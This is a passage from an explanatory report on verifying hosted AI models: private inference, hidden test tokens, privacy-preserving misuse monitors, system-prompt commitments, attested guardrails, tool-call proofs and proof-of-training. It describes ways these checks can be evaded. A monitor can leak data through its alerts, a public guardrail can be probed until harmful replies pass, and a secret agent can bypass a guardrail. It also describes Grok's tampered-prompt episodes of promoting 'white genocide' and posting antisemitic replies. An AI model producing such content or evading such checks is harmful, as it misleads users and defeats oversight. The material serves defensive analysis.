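Merbaum and colleagues need only one server. The clinic adds a random mask *m* to its input *x*, the server multiplies the sum by the weight matrix *W*, and the clinic subtracts *Wm* from the result to get *Wx*. Computing *Wm* directly would take as much work as computing *Wx*, so they build each mask by combining a few randomly chosen columns of a public table. Anyone can multiply the whole table by *W* in advance, and the clinic then combines the matching columns of that product to get *Wm*. The mask looks random only if a particular problem about noisy linear equations is hard, which is a conjecture like those behind the commitment schemes. The clinic verifies the products with a variant of Freivalds' check and computes softmax and the other nonlinear functions itself.

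The masked version needs many round trips, one for each matrix product or group of products. With 200 round trips per token at 10 milliseconds each, the clinic would wait two seconds per token for the network alone. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the private mode for machines with a fast connection, such as a GPU in a TEE that passes most of its work to unprotected GPUs in the same building. In that setting, with a model of 72 billion weights and masks prepared in advance, the protected GPU spends 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token. However, the clinic would again have to trust the TEE with its note.

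Neither scheme suits a closed model. In the one-server version, the clinic needs access to products of the weights and sees the result of every layer, so it could reconstruct the model. A provider that also wants to hide its weights must use one of the slower systems in the table.

### Test tokens that the provider cannot find

Hiding the note also makes it possible to check the provider's work. Pal and colleagues start from any method that keeps the prompt unreadable and add a test to it, for models with public weights:

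1. A trusted party runs the model on many short sequences of three tokens and publishes the scores that the model gives to every possible next token.
2. The clinic picks one of these sequences at random and inserts its tokens at random positions in the note.
3. It also sends a mask, hidden in the same way, that stops the test tokens and the note from influencing each other.
4. The provider runs the model on everything, and the clinic compares the scores at the three test positions with the published ones.

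The provider can't give the test tokens special treatment because it can't tell where they are. For a 500-token note, its chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 21 million.

The scores identify a model precisely. Repeated honest runs on a GPU differed by at most 10.9 on Pal and colleagues' distance measure. An 8-bit version of a Llama model differed by at least 3,499, and a version with one further training step by at least 471. Audits based on replies alone could hardly detect 8-bit compression. However, these distances come from ordinary floating-point runs. Private inference approximates more, so its honest runs might differ by more than 10.9, and the clinic would then need a looser threshold.

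With multi-party computation, the servers can still tell one position from another, so a provider can skip some. If it processes a random half of the positions, it will include all three test tokens about one time in eight. To address this, the clinic in Pal and colleagues' second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the note's tokens. A small program, trained beforehand by a trusted party, then recovers the pattern from the model's output at every position. A provider that skips a position has to guess the pattern, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

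The second version can reject an honest provider's answer. The program recovers the right pattern at each position about 99% of the time, and the clinic is supposed to reject the answer if any position fails. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider would pass only 28% of the time with a 128-token prompt, and less than 1% of the time with the clinic's 500-token note. The clinic would have to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest provider could then skip a few positions.

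Pal and colleagues found their method about 15 times faster than zkLLM, which took ten hours to prove 100 tokens. Proofs have since become faster. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token of a 400-billion-weight model after a 1,024-token prompt. Pal and colleagues' method needed 22 seconds for one token of a 7-billion-weight model after a prompt an eighth as long. Given the difference in size, a clinic that wants only integrity would probably do better with a proof. Pal and colleagues' test tokens make sense for a clinic that already pays for private inference, since they add almost nothing to its cost. That clinic then has to trust the party that prepared the published scores and, if it uses multi-party computation, still has to assume that the servers don't all collude.

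### Watching for misuse

A provider that can't read prompts can't see when a customer is preparing a cyberattack. Even a provider that reads each prompt separately may miss it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research and suggest an attack only when read together. This gives the provider a reason to keep old prompts, which the clinic could reasonably object to.

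Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days if they use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, for business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but its staff do not get the prompts or replies, even for flagged requests. The customer receives the full alert and can share content with OpenAI, for example to appeal. One exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

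Some prompts are still stored, though. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that read OpenAI's implementation guide, reports that the rollout began on 22 September. When a classifier or sampling rule selects an interaction, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must keep this record for at least 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to it, and if the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

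If the system works as described, the clinic no longer has to trust OpenAI's reviewers with the notes. But Convective points out that the promise is about personnel, and OpenAI's automated systems still process the content. Customer-held keys don't change that as long as the software is allowed to use them. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes an older scheme for customer keys, in which OpenAI's service sends a request to the customer's key system whenever it needs to decrypt data. The software can read the data until the customer withdraws permission.

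Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. A program can read the prompts and report only the dangers a provider needs to know about, such as an attack on a power grid. If that program runs in a TEE, customers can also check which program it is, which is a better guarantee than a written policy.

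The objection is that the monitor reads every note, so the clinic has to trust whoever wrote the monitor. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design feasible but difficult to verify. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information.

Alerts can also leak information. Suppose a monitor can choose among 16 categories and four levels of severity, so each of its 64 possible alerts carries 6 bits. A malicious monitor could then use six alerts to send a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 34 bits. More simply, it could raise an alert whenever a note mentions a certain patient. The clinic has some defence, because it also sees the alerts and would wonder why routine notes were triggering them.

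Attestation would show that the monitor hasn't changed, but somebody still has to know what it does. If the provider publishes the monitor's rules, a clinic's expert can inspect them, but an attacker can also use them to rewrite a prompt until it passes. If the provider keeps the rules secret, the clinic needs an auditor whom both sides trust, which is "1 of 1" on Buterin's scale, and the auditor has to check the rules again after every update. Tetali lists trust boundaries, software updates and appeals among the open challenges. Appeals are difficult because a clinic contesting a false alert may have to show the provider the note it wanted to hide.

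So the compatibility argument holds up when the risk is curious employees or overbroad logs, because a monitor that reports only categories is a real improvement in those cases. It is weaker when the provider would misuse the monitor.

Full encryption makes monitoring harder still. With homomorphic encryption, the provider could run a misuse classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would also be encrypted. Normally only the customer could decrypt it, and an attacker would be unlikely to report it. Servers in a multi-party computation could jointly reveal only the alert, but they would have to run a second model privately. Monitoring achieves less for open models anyway, because an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without a provider.

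## Can a user check the system prompt, filters and tools around the model?

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" on X, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A proof that covered only Grok's weights would not have revealed the change, because it was in the prompt.

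According to Newsday, xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so the public could review every change. The published prompts helped outsiders notice a later change. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok was also posting antisemitic replies that week, and the software developer Simon Willison guessed that this instruction and a neighbouring one had caused them (*55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*).

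The guess was reasonable, but xAI blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the failure to an update in an "upstream code path" and later removed outdated code. The serving code assembles the prompt at the time of each request, and nobody outside xAI could compare that prompt with the public file.

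Most companies publish less than xAI did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that six of eight companies disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps, but leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. These prompts also don't apply to its API, which a clinic's app would use. A provider can also add instructions to API requests. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, though he had not supplied it. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a report on each model should include the system prompt, but a clinic can't learn from that report what the provider placed before its patient's note.

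### Looking for a hidden prompt from outside

Hidden text takes up tokens, and many APIs report how many tokens they processed. If a one-character message should come to 11 tokens with the model's official template, and the API reports 36, the other 25 probably belong to a hidden prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this check on 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% deviated from the official template. Only nine consistently reported extra tokens, and five of those reported only one extra token. The check works only if the model's tokeniser is public, and it relies on a count that a dishonest provider could falsify.

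An auditor who knows what the prompt should be can test for it statistically. *Prompt Detective*, a method that *Don't Change My View* (2025) applies to ideological bias, sends the model the same questions several times under each of two prompts. It turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each prompt, and checks whether the averages differ more than chance would explain. The test could easily miss a hidden instruction about one company's drugs if none of the questions mentions those drugs.

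A user who sees only the replies will also find it hard to tell a changed prompt from a changed model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran five open models with each of three added system messages, one of them a single space. Gao's test for model substitution wrongly flagged the unchanged model as substituted in 10 of the 15 cases, and Zhu's did so in eight.

Their own test, AgentProv, made one such mistake. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting", and records which one the model picks. That choice depends largely on training, so a short hidden prompt rarely changes it. If an endpoint fails a text test, passes the tool test and reports extra tokens, the most likely explanation is a hidden prompt, though the auditor still doesn't know what instructions it contains.

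### The fuller statement

Signing requests and replies doesn't let a user check what surrounds the model either. *AEX* states that its signatures can't rule out hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems. To cover them, the provider has to prove more than the basic statement that committed weights produced the answer.

Let *x* be the clinic's request, *s* the system prompt, ρ the random seed and *G* the output filter. (In the basic statement, *s* stood for the random string in a commitment. Each commitment here has such a string too, but the formula omits it.) The model first writes a draft *y*, and the clinic receives *z*. The provider would prove this:

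> There are weights *W*, a system prompt *s*, a seed ρ and a draft *y* such that *W*, *s* and ρ match the commitments made earlier, *y* = *M*_W(*s*, *x*; ρ), and *z* = *G*(*x*, *y*).

*M*_W is the model with weights *W*, plus the template that joins *s* and *x* into one text. The filter *G* can be public, or the provider can commit to it as well.

The provider must make its commitments before the request arrives. Otherwise, as *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes, it can serve one model to its users and answer the auditor's questions with another. It could do the same with two prompts. The proof must also be about the reply the clinic received, not a second one the provider generated for the audit.

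The system prompt makes the proof longer. With a 2,000-token prompt, a 500-token note and a 100-token summary, the proof covers 2,600 tokens instead of 600. But the prompt comes first, so with a causal mask the model's intermediate values for it are the same in every request. In principle, a provider could prove that part once and reuse the proof.

Attestation can cover the same statement with far less computation. The measured program would contain the template and the filter, and would run only if the prompt matched a commitment in its configuration. Attestation also covers the code that assembles the prompt, where xAI located its July failure.

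With such a check in place in May, whoever changed Grok's prompt would have had to put the new commitment in a transparency log, where outsiders would have seen the time of the change, or Grok's replies would have failed the check. But people who read Grok's replies in a social media feed don't run verification software, so X or an independent monitor would have had to check for them.

### What a proof can say about a secret prompt

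Many app makers treat their prompts as trade secrets, but they can publish a commitment instead of the text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit of a private model and publishes a commitment to it, so customers can later check that the company still uses the audited version. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a general version, in which someone commits to a secret rule once and then proves statements about it.

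To show that all users get the same prompt, the provider puts one commitment to the prompt in a transparency log and refers to it in every proof. If the entry dates from March and proofs from June still refer to it, the prompt hasn't changed since March.

Sometimes there are two commitments to compare. Suppose an auditor read the prompt in January and kept a commitment to it, and the clinic receives a new one in June, made with a different random number. The provider can show that both contain the same text. In a toy version, it turns the prompt into a number *m* and computes the commitment 4^*m* × 9^*r*, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. With *m* = 3:

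- In January, *r* = 5 and the commitment is 6.
- In June, *r* = 2 and the commitment is 9.

The provider reveals only the difference between the random numbers, 5 − 2 = 3. Anyone can multiply the June commitment by 9³ and get 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, matching the January commitment. If the prompts differed, the two commitments would also differ by a power of 4, and the provider would have to express that power of 4 as a power of 9 to pass the check. This is easy with numbers this small, but the discrete logarithm assumption rules it out in the large groups that real systems use. The difference doesn't reveal *m*, because *r* is still secret.

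The provider can also prove that its secret prompt contains a required passage, such as "list all allergies". It keeps the passage's starting position secret and proves that the characters from that position match the passage. To prove that a forbidden name is absent, the provider shows that the name doesn't start at any position in the prompt.

Both proofs show only whether certain text appears in the prompt, so a prompt can satisfy them and still defeat their purpose. It might include "list all allergies" but say two paragraphs later that summaries should leave out anything the patient reported only verbally. A prompt that never names a drug company can still favour "the newest branded option".

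Even people who can read the whole prompt may misjudge its effect. In July 2025, xAI's engineers had the full text but still needed experiments to find the lines responsible, according to a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). One of those lines told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Few reviewers would have expected that to contribute to hate speech. A proof about a prompt's text therefore can't establish that the prompt treats patients fairly. The provider can prove how the model behaved with the committed prompt on a given set of test notes, but someone must still decide whether those are the right notes to test.

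A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal the prompt, but users may still be able to get it from the chatbot. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT, Willison asked the chatbot for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. A user who obtains a prompt this way can't check it against the commitment without the random number the provider used to create the commitment.

### Routing and sampling

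Some services choose between several models for each request. The provider can publish a commitment to each model and prove which one produced the reply. If the choice follows a fixed rule, the provider can also commit to the rule and prove that this note led to this model. But if the rule is to use the small model when the servers are busy, the proof depends on a fact outside the computation, and the provider could always claim to be busy. The clinic would therefore do better to pay according to the model identified in each proof.

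Without such a proof, routing is hard to detect. AgentProv detected the substitution when Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 60% of requests, but not on 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it missed the substitution even at 60%. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise calls audits that rely only on replies brittle when a provider changes its routing in response.

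Random sampling gives the provider another way to influence the answer. Suppose the model gives "mild" a probability of 0.6, "slight" 0.3 and "severe" 0.1, and the seed produces the number 0.72. "Mild" covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and "slight" covers 0.6 to 0.9, so the model must write "slight". The proof shows that 0.72 lies in the range for "slight".

If one summary in 50 leaves out an allergy, a provider that can choose the seed freely and tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding one that does. Requiring the provider to commit to a seed before it sees the note prevents this, unless it can guess the note. To guard against guessing, the clinic can send a random number with the note, and the seed can be a hash of that number and the one the provider committed to. If the provider then reports an error and asks the clinic to try again, the clinic should send the same number, because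 a new one would give the provider another seed to try.

### Attested guardrails

An output filter, often called a guardrail, checks a reply before the user sees it. Many guardrails are language models themselves, so a full zero-knowledge proof would have to cover a second model. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE instead. Their method lets a developer keep an AI agent secret and still show that a public guardrail checked its reply:

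1. The TEE loads and measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail.
2. The program then loads the developer's private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. The agent receives the user's request, and the guardrail checks its reply and, where relevant, its tool calls.
4. The TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and the reply.
5. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program.

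Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would have been enough without the enclave, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the enclave's memory. In simulated attacks, the check detected every altered guardrail, signed report and reply.

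The method's name could mislead users, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. In their tests, the safety guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The guardrail has to be public, so a malicious developer can keep testing against it until harmful replies get through. If the agent, which is kept secret, can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

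Another gap in the experiment is that Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, because the attested program called it through OpenRouter. The signature shows that the program requested Llama Guard 3, but not that the company at the other end ran it. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such outside services. A stricter version would run the guardrail model on an attested GPU.

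### Retrieved documents and memory

The clinic's app may look up the patient's drugs in a reference database and add the relevant pages to the request before it summarizes the note. Those pages are part of the model's input, so the statement has to cover them too. The database's publisher can hash all the pages into a tree and publish the root. With a million pages, a proof that a given page belongs to the database needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

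That doesn't show that the search found the right page. A provider could add a genuine page about dosage and leave out another about a dangerous interaction. To rule this out, the provider would have to run the search program in a TEE or prove that no other page scored higher, which involves the scores of all million pages. South develops versions of retrieval, some using TEEs and others using multi-party computation, that keep the documents or queries private while allowing audits.

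An assistant that remembers earlier conversations raises a similar problem, because somebody could edit or delete its memories. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) chains the memories together. After each turn, the agent commits to a hash of its new state, which consists of its previous state, the user's message, the model's response and any tool result. The next turn has to start from the same hash. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy in turn 3 and the provider removes it before turn 9, the hashes no longer match. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so the last proof covers the whole conversation. The chain preserves mistakes too, so a wrong allergy entered in turn 3 stays in the record.

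### Tool calls and web pages

Agents also act on the results of tools, and a provider that runs the tools could invent those results. A saved copy of the internet traffic would not prove that the results are real, because both sides of a TLS connection use the same secret keys after the handshake. The provider could, for example, forge a reply from a drug database, encrypt it with the shared keys, and produce a record that looks just like a real one.

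The usual remedy, known as zkTLS or a web proof, involves a third party called a notary. In one common design it works as follows:

1. The provider and the notary each hold part of the connection's key, so neither can encrypt or decrypt messages alone.
2. The website replies as usual, without needing to know about the notary.
3. The provider commits to the encrypted reply, and the notary signs the commitment.
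4. Only then does the provider get the rest of the key and read the reply.
5. The provider proves that the reply contains, for example, a certain dose, while hiding its login details and the rest of the page.

The clinic must now trust the notary not to collude with the provider. This is "1 of 1" on Buterin's scale, or "1 of N" if several notaries must each confirm the reply. The clinic also relies on the certificate companies that vouch for the website's identity. Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution* suggests using such evidence to show that an agent called a language model, or checked a price before it made a trade. *VET Your Agent* (2025) combines web proofs with trusted hardware and succinct proofs, and uses a document to describe the agent's configuration and the proof systems that a verifier needs to check it.

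*zkAgent*, by Wang, Lou and colleagues, covers the model and its tools in a single proof. It uses zkTLS for a website's reply and, for a tool that is a program, a zkVM, which is a virtual computer that can prove it ran a program correctly. Previous systems proved only the transformer's calculations, but *zkAgent* also proves the step before them, which looks up the list of numbers that stands for each token. Without that step, a provider could prove a correct calculation on numbers that didn't come from the clinic's note.

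*zkAgent* proved a 512-token GPT-2 transcript at 0.40 seconds per token, 767 times faster than zkGPT. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for zkGPT. Xia and colleagues cite a newer proving time of about 0.30 seconds per token. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking that proof took 0.28 seconds. These times are practical for a record that somebody may inspect later, but GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, which FlashProve handles. A faster prover could presumably handle the model's part without changes to the tool proofs.

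*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a much quicker check. Someone reruns the agent's declared model on the recorded input, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that enough characters in the new output match the original, without revealing either output or the prompt. The proof takes less than a second because it covers only the comparison. The clinic still has to trust whoever reran the model.

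*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects that *zkAgent* needs minutes per query, while a personal assistant should respond in under a second. The delay matters if the user has to wait for the proof before acting, as with a payment, but the proof for the clinic's summary can arrive later. The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood and the proof will still verify.

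### Authentic but false

A tool's reply can also be genuine but misleading. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, Grok had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about an earlier version of Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". A web proof would have confirmed that the search results were genuine, and the weights and prompt could have matched their commitments, but Grok would still have given the wrong answer. To address this, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

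For the clinic, the chain might end with a statement that a drug database sent "50 mg" at 10:42. If an editor at the database typed 50 instead of 5, every proof from the website to the summary would still be valid. The clinic could have the app consult a second database, which helps unless one copied the figure from the other. Otherwise, it has to trust the database's editors, as the doctor would when looking up the dose by hand.

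## Can a developer prove where the weights came from?

A clinic that uses a model trusts the developer's account of how it was trained. Suppose the developer says it fine-tuned an open model on 200,000 notes from hospitals whose patients consented. For that to be true of the model the clinic uses, the file must be the one the developer released, training on those notes by the stated method must have produced the weights, and the notes must be genuine and lawfully obtained. A signature can establish who released the file with very little computation. Proving the training takes far more computation, and no proof can show that the notes are genuine.

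### Signed model files

A model release usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and tokeniser. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing them together. The developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). If anybody changes a weight afterwards, the file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

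Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign a tampered model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore recommends signing without one:

1. The training software proves its own identity, or its developer's, to a certificate authority and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
2. It signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log.
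3. The user checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, and the proof that the log contains both.

The log lets a company notice if a rogue insider has released a model in its name. The user has to trust the certificate authority and the service that confirmed the identity.

The software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

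A signature is less useful to the clinic than to someone who downloads the model, because the clinic never receives the file. The clinic's provider would still have to prove or attest that it loaded the signed weights. A provider that rounds the weights to fewer bits also creates a new file that the developer hasn't signed, which can be a security risk. In a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif cites a 2025 result in which attackers planted malicious weights in rounded models with 88.7% success, and the models passed standard security checks.

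The signature also doesn't show how the model was trained, so a developer can validly sign a model that it trained on stolen records. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, places plain signatures at the lowest of three levels. The middle level links a model to the other models and components it depends on, and the highest adds structured statements that software can check against a policy. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were planning to add fields for training data and hardware to the OpenSSF format. If the developer fills in those fields itself, the clinic has a signed claim about the data, which may help in court but doesn't prove that the claim is true.

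### Training logs and forged histories

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Take a model with a single weight, *w* = 2, that predicts *w* × *x*. For the training example *x* = 1, *y* = 5, it predicts 2, so its error is 2 − 5 = −3. Multiplying the error by *x* gives the gradient, also −3. To reduce the error, training subtracts the gradient times a learning rate from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3.

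*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a log of their training steps. The log contains checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and the examples and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the log. The verifier has to accept small differences caused by GPU rounding. To save work, it can repeat only the largest updates, on the theory that a forged history will contain suspiciously large jumps.

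The scheme was meant partly for ownership disputes. Someone who stole the finished weights would have no log, and Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing one by working backwards would take at least as much computation as training.

Attackers soon found shortcuts. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced one in which the thief invents a starting point and places checkpoints along a straight line between it and the stolen weights. The thief keeps the checkpoints close together and alters the training examples so that they barely move the weights. Every recomputed step then falls within the verifier's tolerance.

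In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack needs loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance, and that a verifier can block it by spacing checkpoints more closely. But the team, which included several of the scheme's inventors, also found attacks that took less computation and worked across different settings. For example, because the verifier checks only the largest updates, a forger can carry out a few large ones honestly and fake the rest. The team concluded that a provably robust version of the scheme requires a better theory of how deep learning models train.

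*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol that makes forgery harder. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. The verifier also tests each checkpoint on its latest batch, because a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. A checkpoint that does no better on that batch is suspect. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but a soundness theorem would be a stronger guarantee because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

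Different data can also produce the same update. In the toy model, the example *x* = 3, *y* = 7 gives an error of 6 − 7 = −1 and a gradient of −3, so it also moves the weight from 2 to 2.3. A developer that trained on one example could log the other, and recomputing the step would confirm the false entry. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls this forgeability. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses similar logs to argue that "unlearning", or removing a record's influence from a trained model, is not always well defined. If a patient withdraws consent, a log may therefore be poor evidence that the developer has unlearned the patient's record. Committing to the data and their order before training makes such substitutions much harder.

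### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the verifier's recomputation. For the toy step, the developer would commit to the old weight, the example and the new weight, and prove that the new weight, 2.3, follows from the other values without revealing any of the three. The next proof has to start from the commitment to 2.3, so the developer can't skip a step or insert one.

A real training step has a forward pass, a backward pass that computes the gradient of every weight from the last layer to the first, and a weight update. The proof uses the same sumcheck and lookup techniques as a proof of inference, but it must also cover the backward pass and the update, and it must be repeated for every step.

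Most systems for language models therefore prove only fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, the thin matrices contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original. The developer still has to prove calculations that use the frozen weights, but not updates to them.

VeriLoRA, a prover of this kind, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 GPU. Xia and colleagues say this is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. They also report that proving a step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The prover fits on an 80 GB chip only because it handles one layer at a time.

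Each step in those tests used a single training example. At that rate, proving one pass over the developer's 200,000 notes would take one GPU between nine and nineteen months. With 100 GPUs, the developer could finish in three to six days, since it can prove different steps in parallel once it has the checkpoints. That is expensive for a fine-tuned model, but possible if the model will serve many hospitals.

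*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also covers how the developer chooses its data. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights, and a manifest of sources, licences and settings. It then either picks batches with a public seed, so that anyone can replay the selection, or picks them secretly and proves that they came from the dataset. Proving a single training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The proofs combine into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, which a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds.

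One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so at those speeds the proofs would take 15 to 27 hours. However, Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it isn't clear whether this system is faster than VeriLoRA. The approximations that make the training provable also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the overheads of earlier systems, which prove the training of much smaller models. The table compares some of those figures with the ones above.

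| System | Model | Scope of the proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Training run | 10 minutes |
| ZkAudit | Image model, 3.5 million | One step | 328 s |
| Kaizen | Image model, 10.1 million | One step | 882 s |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | One LoRA step | 122 to 249 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, size not reported | One LoRA step | 16.8 to 31.2 s |

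*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a second use of ZkAudit. Once the developer has proved the training, an auditor can ask for other calculations on the hidden data and weights. For example, the auditor could have the developer prove how many notes came from each hospital.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually reveal the training method to the verifier, who needs it to check the proof. Developers often treat the method as a trade secret, so some may refuse to produce these proofs even if they become easier to produce.

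In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) propose proving the narrower claim that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base model only within set limits. For example, the developer could prove that it changed few weights, or that the total change was small. Such a proof doesn't identify the training data, and a small change can still be harmful.

### Proving a result instead of the training

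Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each step by checking the finished model. An auditor and a developer go through the following steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the model's score on those texts.

Because the developer commits before it sees the texts, it can't train the model on them first. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 512-token text, it is an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the model's operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer.

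The usual measure is loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raised the typical probability of the correct next token from about 27% to 37%. If the clinic's developer claimed a similar improvement, an auditor could test the claim with medical notes the developer had never seen.

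From the result, the clinic would learn that the model predicts medical text well, but not what data it was trained on. A model trained on stolen records could get the same score as one trained on notes used with patients' consent. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

### Attesting or repeating the run

A developer could also train the model inside TEEs. The measured program would hash the dataset and the starting weights, train the model, and sign a report containing those hashes and the hash of the finished weights. As with serving, this would take much less computation than a proof, but the report would be weaker evidence if the developer owned the machines and could install an interposer. Akgül and colleagues suggest using the TEE only to attest that nobody has altered the program that selects the batches.

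An auditor can instead repeat part of the training, but it then needs data and weights that the developer wants to keep secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust. The auditor receives only hashes of the files. The developer checks that the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, then loads the files. The cluster then runs the auditor's tests. Both sides have to inspect the cluster, because a hidden connection could leak the model and a tampered machine could approve a false log.

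Refereed delegation could also check training. Two parties run the same computation, and a referee settles any disagreement between them. But if a training run costs $100 million, the second run would add about another $100 million.

### Counting the computation in a frontier training run

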